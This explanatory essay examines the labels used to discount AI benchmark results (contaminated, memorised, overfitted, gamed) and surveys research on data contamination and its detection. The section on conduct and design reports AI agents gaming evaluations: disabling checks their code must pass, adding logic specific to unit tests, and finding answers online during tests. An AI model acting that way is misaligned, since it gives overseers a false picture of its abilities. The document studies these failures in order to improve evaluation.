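# Contaminated, memorised, overfitted, gamed: the labels that disqualify AI benchmark results

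## What a benchmark score claims

A benchmark is a standardised test for an AI system, consisting of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the system's responses. Most systems tested today are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write code or operate other software. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Researchers use the scores to decide which methods work, and buyers and governments read them as evidence of what a system can do. If a model gets 92% on a mathematics benchmark, people generally take it to be good at mathematics. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report a benchmark score and the ability it is meant to measure as if they were the same thing.

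Evaluators who distrust a benchmark score tend to use one of a few labels. They may call the score contaminated because the questions were in the training data, or say that the model memorised the answers, that the developers overfitted to the test, or that the model gamed it. Each of these disqualifying labels names a reason to think that the score does not support a claim based on it. People often use the labels interchangeably, although they are objections to different parts of the reasoning from a score to an ability.

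### The parts of a test

An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. A runner does three 60-yard sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how far he runs in a week (540 yards).

The grader is whatever decides whether an answer counts as correct. For GSM8K, a program can compare the model's final number with the stored one. Other benchmarks use a second language model or a person as the judge. Graders often check less than the item asks for. Stoltz and colleagues mention an instruction-following benchmark that asks for a riddle about hospitals without punctuation, but checks the answer only by searching for punctuation marks. Any unpunctuated text will pass, even if it isn't a riddle.

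The meaning of a score also depends on whether the model could have seen the items beforehand. A held-out set consists of items that the testers keep from the model and its developers until scoring. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the modern form of this practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, began giving its contractors public data for building their systems and scoring the results on data they had not seen. Most language-model benchmarks are public, as Kearns notes. Anyone can therefore repeat a test, but the items can also end up in training data. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has launched a programme that scores models on blind data instead, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

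Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools and memory during the test, so the score belongs to the model and the harness together. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript, which is the complete record of what the model wrote and did in one attempt, from the outcome. For example, a transcript may end with the model announcing that a flight is booked, while the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

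A percentage score depends on how many attempts the testers allow and how many must succeed. An agent that succeeds in 75% of single attempts passes about 98% of the time if it needs only one success in three attempts, but about 42% of the time if all three must succeed.

### From the score to the ability

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that people present benchmark results as direct measurements of capability when they are really inferences. The inference from "92% on this benchmark" to "good at mathematics" has four steps:

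1. The grader marked these items correct.
2. The model did what the items asked.
3. It would do as well on new items of the same kind.
4. It therefore has the ability named in the claim.

The grader's marks are on record, but they can be wrong. The answer key may contain errors, an item may be ambiguous, or the grader may reject valid solutions. An evaluator who calls a test faulty is disputing the accuracy of the marks and every claim that depends on them.

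Even if the marks are right, a model may have earned them without doing the task, either by coming across the answer somewhere in the test environment or by submitting something that satisfies the grader but isn't a solution. People call this gaming the test. It is unlikely on a written arithmetic quiz with no tools, but a real possibility for an agent with web access and a file system. The transcript is the natural place to look for it.

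Statisticians know the step to new items best. Write $f$ for the model and $(x_i, y_i)$ for an item and its correct answer, and let $\ell$ be 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong. The test gives the average error on the $n$ items in the benchmark,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

whereas the claim concerns the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$ on items that nobody has drawn yet. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that together justify going from $\hat{R}$ to $R$: the items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Training on the items breaks the independence from the model. So does trying out many versions of a model and keeping whichever did best on the test. The labels contaminated, memorised and overfitted all belong here. The damage is a matter of degree,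 though. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that some dependence between model and items leaves the inference standing with wider error bounds.

This step can fail even when nobody has done anything wrong. On a 100-item benchmark, a score of 92% has a margin of error of roughly five points either way from the random selection of items alone. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar items. Its analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

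The last step is to attach a word like "mathematics" to the result. This word names the construct, which is the ability the test is meant to measure, and critics can object that the test is a poor choice for measuring it. A model might legitimately solve grade-school word problems, including new ones, without being much good at proofs.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that a measurement $M$ supports an interpretation $I$ only together with assumptions $A$. They borrow an image from the educational-testing theorist Michael Kane, in which the steps are spans of a bridge and one failed span may undermine the conclusion even if the others are sound. Their own steps run from generalisation to new data, through extrapolation to other benchmarks, to the theoretical task itself. None of them covers whether the model did the task at all, presumably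 because their cases are image classifiers and statistical predictions from survey data, where the model cannot do anything else.

### Construct validity

Nobody can observe intelligence or conscientiousness directly, so psychologists have worried since at least the 1950s about whether tests measure the traits they are named for. They call this construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon the test is supposed to measure. Validity in this sense depends on how the score is interpreted. The same GSM8K score might be good evidence about school arithmetic and weak evidence about logical reasoning.

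Bean and colleagues studied how carefully benchmark designers handle this. They used keywords and a language model to filter 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, then had 29 experts assess the remaining 445, each of which introduced a benchmark. The experts recorded how each paper defined the phenomenon being measured, how the designers chose and scored the items, and what support they offered for their claims.

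Definitions were the weakest part. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks rested on a definition that most people in the field would accept. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Easily available data supplied all the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the items in another 27.0%. This can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so success on its questions does not predict success with awkward numbers. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% offered any evidence for construct validity.

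These percentages are less precise than they look. Only 46 papers had two reviewers, whose agreement was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, the finding on definitions fits an earlier argument by Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, that AI researchers tend to go from a broad concept to a test without first defining the concept precisely. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a claim that a model can "reason" would need both a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities and benchmarks that test those relations.

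The review covers what designers wrote about their tests, not whether the tests measure what their names suggest. Scores can provide some evidence on that. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models in much the same order, and a reasoning benchmark should agree less well with one for another concept, such as knowledge. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks of each kind agreed among themselves. In one comparison, a shared answer format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

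Desai and colleagues' most striking case is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues concede that they did not correct for a general ability that might lift a model's scores on everything. That is a serious reservation about their result for reasoning and knowledge, but it matters less for BBQ, because a bias test that tracks general ability is no better than one that tracks reasoning.

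Kearns hopes that flaws in individual benchmarks will cancel out if researchers combine enough benchmarks. This works to the extent that the flaws are unrelated. The result on answer formats is some reason to think that benchmarks of similar design share the same flaws, in which case adding more of them would not help much.

### Unsupported is not the same as false

Two candidates, Anna and Ben, sit the same mathematics exam, and both score 92%. The examiner then learns that Ben had the answer key. She is right to strike out his mark, but she would be wrong to write in his file that he cannot do mathematics, because he may still be the best mathematician in the room.

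Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the point exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{able} \mid 92\%)}{P(\text{unable} \mid 92\%)} = \frac{P(92\% \mid \text{able})}{P(92\% \mid \text{unable})} \times \frac{P(\text{able})}{P(\text{unable})}$$

The first fraction on the right is large for Anna, because people who cannot do mathematics rarely score 92%. It is close to 1 for Ben, because he had the answer key and would have scored about that whether or not he could do mathematics. The odds that he can are therefore about the same as before the exam. Similarly, a disqualifying label supports the claim that a model's score does not show the ability, but makes it no more or less likely that the model lacks the ability.

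If people who get hold of an answer key usually need one, then Ben's conduct is evidence against him, but his 92% is not. This inference is also weaker for models. Bean and colleagues note that test items are likely to end up in training data even when developers act in good faith, so a contaminated score need not reflect a weakness that somebody was trying to hide.

A label also doesn't always invalidate the whole score. If Ben's key covered 30 of the exam's 100 questions and he got all 30 right, he answered 62 of the other 70 without help. That is 89%, and a claim based on those 70 questions still holds. Similarly, Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably inflated GSM8K scores over time, but they still call the benchmark generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics.

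People also confuse the two conclusions when they talk about benchmarks in general. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the review by Bean and colleagues and concludes that the systematic lack of "(evidence for) construct validity" makes many benchmarks largely useless and misleading. The brackets blur the difference between lacking validity and lacking evidence for it. The review mostly counted missing definitions and missing defences, and a test may be good even if its designer never defended it.

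A claim that a model lacks an ability needs its own evidence. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites an account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". The paper also distinguishes having a competence from displaying it on a given occasion. A low score therefore needs as much scrutiny as a high one. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

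Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a version of this mistake from sociology. In 2017, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of teenagers in a long-running US survey had turned out. Even the best models did poorly, scoring 0.19 for school grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The low scores supported the claim that prediction from the data researchers typically have is likely to be poor, but not the broader claim that lives are unpredictable. The survey held 12,942 variables on only 4,242 families, and later interviews turned up influences it had never recorded, such as one child's supportive network outside her immediate family.

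The remedy is for Ben to sit a new paper without the answer key. If he scores 40% under fair conditions, the examiner has her first real evidence that he is weak at mathematics. If he scores 91%, he was probably good at it all along, but the mark she struck out still wasn't evidence of that.

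## The published lists of invalidity labels

Researchers have published several lists of reasons for discounting a test result. The lists overlap less than their titles suggest, mainly because their compilers had different purposes. A scientist checking her own analysis for errors needs different categories from an outsider investigating what a company trained its model on. Neither set of categories is much help to someone watching an agent use a web browser to complete a task.

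### Leakage in scientific research

The forerunner of the current lists, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), is about predictive models used in scientific research, not language models. Scientists train these models to predict something, such as a diagnosis, and use their accuracy as evidence for a scientific claim. Kapoor and Narayanan found 20 papers, from 17 fields, that reported errors in this kind of research, affecting 329 studies in all. All 20 described some form of data leakage, a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The model looks accurate in the study, but the relationship it relies on won't be there in new data.

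Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types, by which condition of a fair test the researchers broke. Four types break the separation between training data and test data: having no separate test set, preparing the two sets together, using the test set to help choose the model's inputs, and leaving duplicates across both sets. The fifth type is giving the model an input it shouldn't have. For example, one study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The remaining three types occur when the test data don't represent the cases that the claim is about. The test data may predate the training data, come from the same patients as the training data, or leave out the borderline cases that are hardest to diagnose.

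To see how much leakage matters, Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four of them claimed that complex machine-learning models did better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in those four papers and no others. After they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new analysis therefore removed support for the claim and also gave some evidence that the complex models were no better.

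They could do this because all 12 papers had shared their data and code. Language-model developers rarely do. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) checked the ten top models on a public leaderboard and found that none of the developers had disclosed the training data. Much of the later work on contamination is about what outsiders can conclude without seeing that data.

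### Severity, form and evidence

The most intuitive way to sort contamination is by how much the model saw. Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, distinguish four levels, which they rank from mild to severe:

1. At the semantic level, the training data contain material derived from the benchmark, or on the same topic or from the same source.
2. At the information level, they contain facts about the benchmark, such as how often each answer is the correct one.
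3. At the data level, they contain the questions without the answers.
4. At the label level, they contain the questions with the answers.

For the GSM8K item about the runner, label-level exposure would mean the model had seen both the problem and its answer, "540". Xu and colleagues add that severe contamination is easier to detect, since an evaluator can search for an exact question and answer but not for everything on the same topic.

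People can use a ranking like this to correct scores. *DCR* (2025) estimates the risk at each of the four levels, combines the estimates into one factor and adjusts a model's accuracy with it. Across nine models and three kinds of task, the adjusted accuracy was within 4% of an uncontaminated baseline on average.

Experiments in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) give some reason to doubt the ranking, though. GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, often gained as much from training on other data from the same domain as from training on the test data. If that holds for larger models, exposure at the mildest level can inflate a score as much as exposure at the worst. Results from one small model aren't conclusive, but they suggest measuring the inflation directly instead of inferring it from the level.

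Palavalli and colleagues' categories describe how test data changed on the way into the training data. A leaked test set may be incomplete or have other documents between its items. An individual item may lack its answer, have new wording or include added text. A search for exact copies will miss many of these altered items.

The Contamination Transparency Card, a template for documenting a benchmark on release, classifies contamination by how the benchmark overlaps with the training data. Nourbakhsh and colleagues proposed it in *Are LLM Benchmarks Already Contaminated?* (2026), after reviewing 55 studies. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes its four tiers. Overlap is exact if the item itself reached the training data, syntactic if a paraphrased or reshuffled version did, semantic if a translated or reformulated version did, and task-level if only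 the format or the pattern of reasoning did.

People disagree about whether all of these are contamination. A model that solves a reworded problem might be recalling the original or reasoning, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) acknowledges the dispute and counts rewording as contamination, on the grounds that some applications depend mainly on the form of the text.

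Fu and colleagues make the choice explicit. They define a function $b(x, x')$ that equals 1 if two texts count as the same and 0 otherwise. A model $M$ with training data $D_M$ has seen an item $x$ if

$$\exists\, x' \in D_M \ \text{such that}\ b(x, x') = 1.$$

The researcher chooses $b$. A strict choice counts only exact copies, while a loose one also counts paraphrases. Two researchers could therefore agree on exactly what the training data contains and still disagree about whether an item is contaminated.

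Fu and colleagues' main contribution is to sort the methods of detecting contamination by what each one assumes. They reviewed 50 papers and found eight assumptions. Three of these are that a model assigns a higher probability to a text it has seen than to one it hasn't, that it can continue, word for word, a text it has seen, and that it does much better on a benchmark it has seen than on an altered copy. They conclude that six of the eight can fail under some conditions, and they class the other two, including the one about altered copies, as unverified.

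*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) takes a related approach, sorting detection methods by whether the investigator knows the training data and how much of the model they can inspect. Both schemes classify ways of finding leaks rather than kinds of leak, so the same leaked item could fall under several headings, depending on how somebody looked for it. They help a reader who has been told that a benchmark is clean and wants to know how someone could check.

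### Remedies

Angulo and colleagues take the position of an evaluator who has taken some precautions, is about to publish a score, and needs to know what could still be wrong. They order five types of contamination so that each remains after the usual remedy for the one before it: direct, derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired.

If the designer of a medical benchmark keeps it private, the items never reach the training data, which prevents direct contamination. But if the items were written from published case reports, the model may have been trained on those reports. Angulo and colleagues' central claim is that a private test set prevents only direct contamination. Precautions about training data can't prevent acquired contamination, in which the model obtains the answer during the test. A benchmark's designers can't rule this out for everyone who later runs it, so Angulo and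 colleagues want the person reporting a score to record it. A form that documents the benchmark on release, like the Contamination Transparency Card, is completed too early to do so.

The remedies don't match the types as neatly as this suggests. According to Angulo and colleagues, publishing a procedure for generating fresh items mitigates direct, temporal and distributional contamination. They also admit that distributional contamination looks much like a failure of construct validity. It differs in that the training data caused it, but an evaluator who sees a score fall may be unable to tell the cause. They have also not tried the five types on a broad set of documented cases. Still, sorting by remedy has a practical advantage over sorting by severity, because readers can treat "we kept the test set private" as a claim about one kind of contamination rather than a general reassurance.

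### Conduct and design

The evaluators' lists came from tests of agents. Hamin and Edelman wrote *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. They used an AI tool to search transcripts of the center's past evaluations for cheating and sorted what they found into two categories. In solution contamination, a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automated scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task.

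SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software, had examples of both. Some models looked up later versions of the software they were supposed to repair, and others disabled checks that their code had to pass.

Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition doesn't mention intent. Angulo and colleagues adopt the distinction between the two categories and suggest applying it by asking whether the model changed what it knew about the answer or what the grader would do with the answer it already had. They keep the categories separate because the remedies differ. Isolating the model from the answers doesn't fix a weak grader, and a better grader can't detect whether the model looked up a correct answer.

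Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, look for faults in the benchmark instead of in the model's conduct. They drew on a study of 17 widely used benchmarks to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two equivalences:

$$\text{has the ability} \;\overset{\text{task validity}}{\Longleftrightarrow}\; \text{completes the task} \;\overset{\text{outcome validity}}{\Longleftrightarrow}\; \text{gets a passing mark}$$

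The checklist covers undeserved failures as well as undeserved passes. An impossible task violates task validity because a capable agent can't complete it, and a grader that rejects correct solutions violates outcome validity. The checklist also covers how designers report results. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven and limitations in the reporting of all ten.

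One case from Zhu and colleagues shows why it helps to have a label for the benchmark as well as one for the model. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent should recognise this and refuse. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that returned nothing, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. That score is no evidence that the empty agent understands ticketing rules, but it would be odd to say that an agent that did nothing had cheated.

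The definition of task validity is broader than the ten checks that go with it. The checks cover practical matters such as software versions, leftovers from earlier tasks and whether the agent can reach the answers. A benchmark could pass all ten and still measure something other than the ability in its name, as BBQ seems to. The checks are more useful for finding faults in how a test was built than for deciding whether it was the right test to build.

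Designers can also use the checklist on their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results, goes through all three parts. The agent has no access to the held-out test set, a separate agent computes every score, and another checks the transcripts for gaming. According to the paper, the main remaining gap is that it has no comparison with human researchers.

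### How the lists fit together

Suppose a coding agent finds a later version of the software it is repairing and copies the fix. Hamin and Edelman would call this "solution contamination", and Angulo and colleagues would call it "acquired contamination". Zhu and colleagues would say that the designers failed to isolate the agent from the answer. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, this is not contamination, because nothing went wrong in training.

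The table matches the lists' categories for ten kinds of failure. A dash means a list has no category for the failure. Most matches are approximate because the lists classify failures on different principles. The column for Zhu and colleagues covers only task and outcome validity. All of Palavalli and colleagues' categories belong in the first two rows.

| What went wrong | Kapoor and Narayanan | Xu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Transparency Card | Angulo and colleagues | Hamin and Edelman | Zhu and colleagues |
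|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training data held the item and its answer | No clean separation | Label | Direct | Exact | Direct | – | – |
| The training data held a reworded or translated item | Non-independent data | Semantic | Indirect | Syntactic or semantic | Direct | – | – |
| The training data held the source of the item | – | Semantic | – | – | Derivative | – | – |
| The training data postdated the event to predict | Temporal leakage | – | – | – | Temporal | – | – |
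| The training data held the same kind of task | – | – | Task | Task-level | Distributional | – | – |
| Developers made choices using the test set | No clean separation | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| The test cases did not represent those in the claim | Sampling bias | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| The model found the answer during the test | Illegitimate input (loosely) | – | – | – | Acquired | Solution contamination | Task validity |
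| The model satisfied the grader without doing the task | – | – | – | – | – | Grader gaming | Outcome validity |
| A faulty test failed a capable model | – | – | – | – | – | – | Task or outcome validity |

The contamination surveys fill the upper rows and the evaluators' lists fill the lower ones. Only Angulo and colleagues cover much of both, and they note that the two literatures rarely cite each other. They exclude grader gaming because it gives the model no information about the answer.

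The most surprising gap is in the sixth row, where only the forerunner has a category for picking the version of a model that did best on the test. The later lists probably omit this because they track how test information gets into the model. Here the information reaches the developers, who can act on it without putting any test items into the training data.

The last row is nearly as empty. The contamination surveys give many reasons to think a score is too high and none to think it is too low. Poor elicitation can also produce a low score, for instance if the testers allowed too few attempts. None of the lists includes poor elicitation as a separate type, although Angulo and colleagues ask evaluators to report it alongside contamination.

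Angulo and colleagues say that their derivative type is the only one without an earlier label. Xu and colleagues' semantic level comes close to being one, because it includes material from the same source as the benchmark. But it also includes material derived from the benchmark, which needs a different remedy. Keeping the benchmark items private would stop paraphrases of them from reaching the training data, but it would not keep out a source that was already public.

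### Words that change meaning

"Contamination" is the label most likely to cause confusion. In most of the surveys it means overlap between training and test data, but Hamin and Edelman, like Angulo and colleagues, also apply it to answers that a model finds during the test. A benchmark written after a model finished training can therefore be uncontaminated in the usual sense even if an agent with web access finds the answers soon after publication. Calling the first problem "training contamination" and the second "solution contamination" is clearer.

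Even people who use "contamination" to refer to training data disagree on whether it means a fact about the data or an effect on the score. Fu and colleagues count an item as contaminated if the model was trained on it. Xu and colleagues also require the exposure to distort the results. If a model was trained on an item once and learned nothing from it, the item is contaminated only under the first definition. An evaluator who finds test items in a training set has proved contamination in Fu and colleagues' sense, but she still has to show that the score is wrong.

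The lists also disagree on what the names of subtypes mean. Xu and colleagues call content "derivative" if it comes from the benchmark, whereas Angulo and colleagues' derivative contamination involves the material that the benchmark came from. Fu and colleagues' "indirect" contamination, such as a summary of a test item, sounds like Angulo and colleagues' derivative type but belongs under their direct type. "Semantic" contamination can mean little more than a shared topic on Xu and colleagues' scale, but on the Contamination Transparency Card it means a version of the item itself.

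"Leakage" is broader than any of these. Kapoor and Narayanan use it even for a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases, though no information about the test reached the model. "Reward hacking" is also a loose term, usually meaning that a model earns a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Angulo and colleagues point out that OpenAI applied it to agents searching the web for benchmark answers, which would count as solution contamination in Hamin and Edelman's categories. The choice of label matters because somebody who hears "reward hacking" may try to fix the grader when the problem is web access.

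"Overfitting" is ambiguous for coding benchmarks because the benchmark is a test that often contains other tests. The grader often runs unit tests, short programs that each check one part of the code a model submits. Hamin and Edelman found models adding logic specific to these tests. "Test overfitting" is a natural name for this, though it differs from the statistical overfitting Kapoor and Narayanan have in mind when they warn against testing a model on its own training data.

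In the statistical case, developers have fitted a model to a benchmark, so the model's score should drop on new items. In the coding case, the model has fitted a program to a particular set of unit tests. It may do the same on every new item, so its score needn't drop. To detect this, an evaluator has to read the code or run it against tests the model couldn't have predicted.

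## Contaminated: test material in the training data

Training data is contaminated when it contains test items or material that gives away their answers. Language models learn from large parts of the public web, where people post benchmarks, discuss them and write up solutions. An evaluator who suspects contamination has to find the material and then work out how it affected the score, and the second task is usually harder.

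### Three routes into the training data

In direct contamination, the training data contains the test items themselves. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. A dataset from the last stage of training contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The model's ZebraLogic score, which the developers had reported, rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase, and the developers have since fixed the error.

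Angulo and colleagues propose calling contamination direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. A translation or paraphrase of a test item therefore counts, because whoever wrote it must have had access to the item.

In derivative contamination, the test item is private, but the training data contains the document it was based on. Suppose a law professor writes secret exam questions from published court judgments and changes the names. A model trained on the judgments may reproduce each court's decision without any legal reasoning. Training on the source document counts as contamination only if it lets the model answer without using the ability the result is meant to show. This condition matters because people also learn law by reading judgments. If the professor claims only to test knowledge of case law, training on the judgments doesn't undermine that claim.

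Temporal contamination occurs when a model's training data reveals the outcome of an event that the model is asked to predict. It mostly affects backtesting, in which evaluators test a forecaster on past events so that they don't have to wait for the results. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the example of asking whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model trained on later text may reproduce the answer from its training data instead of forecasting it. The rule is to compare the date the answer became known with the model's training cutoff, which is the date of the latest text it learned from. An answer known before the cutoff may have leaked, but one that became known later can't have, provided the model has no search tools and no later training.

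Keeping a test private therefore doesn't prevent derivative or temporal contamination. Even if a forecasting question is written today and kept secret, the training data of a model trained last month might already include the outcome. *TEMPO* (2026) points out that temporal leakage doesn't depend on the model reproducing any particular text. Angulo and colleagues suggest other remedies for these two routes, such as items that require combining several sources and questions about events still unresolved at the cutoff.

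### Forecasts about the past

Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date is not a reliable fix. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably judge when a piece of their knowledge dates from. Evaluators have therefore tended to look for temporal contamination by checking whether a model scores higher on questions that resolved before its cutoff than on those that resolved after it.

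Zhang and Stadie show that this check can make a clean model look contaminated. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench, a benchmark of real forecasting questions, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have leaked. They then split each model's questions into an older and a newer half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, the pattern that evaluators read as leakage.

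The likely reason is that a model's knowledge goes stale. It knows more about the months around its cutoff than about the following year, which is a legitimate advantage. Zhang and Stadie also prove that, without information from outside the backtest, the same scores are compatible with no leakage and with a great deal of it, however many questions are added. So a model with equal scores before and after its cutoff isn't necessarily clean either.

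Their model of how leaked knowledge affects a forecast explains why even a faint memory matters. Let $P_{\text{hon}}$ be the probability that the model would have given honestly, $Y$ the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and $w$ the strength of the leak, from 0 to 1. The actual forecast is

$$P = (1-w)\,P_{\text{hon}} + w\,Y.$$

Forecasters often measure error as the square of the distance between forecast and outcome. If the model would have forecast 40% without the leak and the event happened, the error is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. With $w = 0.5$, the forecast moves halfway to the outcome, to 70%, and the error falls by three quarters to $0.3^2 = 0.09$. In general, the leak reduces the error by a fraction $w(2-w)$, so the absolute reduction is largest on questions that the model would otherwise have got badly wrong.

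To test this, Zhang and Stadie continued training two copies of one of Alibaba's Qwen models on text that differed only in its news-style documents about forecasting questions, which stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. They randomly assigned each of 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 such documents. The two copies did about equally well on questions with no documents, and the advantage of the copy trained on the outcomes grew with each increase in the number of documents. At 64 documents, its advantage was about 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. The formula fitted most groups of questions but overestimated the effect on the hardest.

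A backtest can also give away answers that are not in the training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns about questions written after the fact. Suppose a tester in 2025 asks whether a company will go bankrupt before 2030. The tester can grade the question in 2025 only if the company has already gone bankrupt, so a clever forecaster would answer yes without knowing anything about the company. This also inflates the score, but it is a fault in the test rather than training contamination.

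### Searching by wording

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for test items. The usual method is to split each item into short overlapping sequences of words and look for those sequences in the data. OpenAI searched for sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 and for strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes several variants. Some developers calculate what share of an item's sequences appear in the training data, and Meta's method for Llama 2 allowed a few mismatched words.

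These searches are fast and easy to interpret, but a light edit to the text can defeat them. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the classic demonstration. Angulo and colleagues recount that rephrased test items got past the word-sequence filters, and that training on them raised a 13-billion-parameter model, small even then, to the level of GPT-4. Yang and colleagues also built a detector that first searched for text similar in meaning to a test item, then had GPT-4 compare the candidates with the item. Later searches have mostly kept this two-stage design.

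Another option, which needs less computation, is to loosen the word search. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) built a search engine that accepts similar words and small insertions and deletions. They searched FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of about 1.4 trillion words and punctuation marks, for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. They flagged a question if at least 80% of its ten-word sequences had a close match.

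Exact matching flagged 338 questions, or 13.2%. The looser search added 36, and a manual check confirmed 29 of these. One came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. It asks how charges flow in a direct-current circuit, and the corpus contained nearly the same sentence with the answer at the end.

Eleven of the 29 were the same problem with different numbers. For example, a question from a mathematics benchmark asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus contained a version with 139 and 19, followed by its solution. That version shows the method but not the answer (18), so this case is closer to familiarity with a template, which belongs under overfitting.

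The count of 338 could also overstate or understate the contamination. Yoneda and colleagues searched only for the questions, so some of the matches may have appeared without an answer. But their search compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States" and would miss a thorough paraphrase.

### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for duplicates that word searches miss. They call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. For instance, one item in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The Olmo 3 training data contained a function that did this by a different method, with different variable names and comments. The two share few word sequences, but a programmer who understood one could write the other.

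Spiesberger and colleagues searched a random 1% of the data from Olmo 3's main training run and all of its post-training data, which developers use after the main run to make a model follow instructions. An embedding model converted each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. For each test item, the researchers took the closest 0.1% of the training texts, selected 100 of them from each dataset, and had a language model decide which were duplicates. A second, stronger model rechecked the texts that the first one flagged.

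They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of the items in CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. No single published filtering method caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the methods together caught 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

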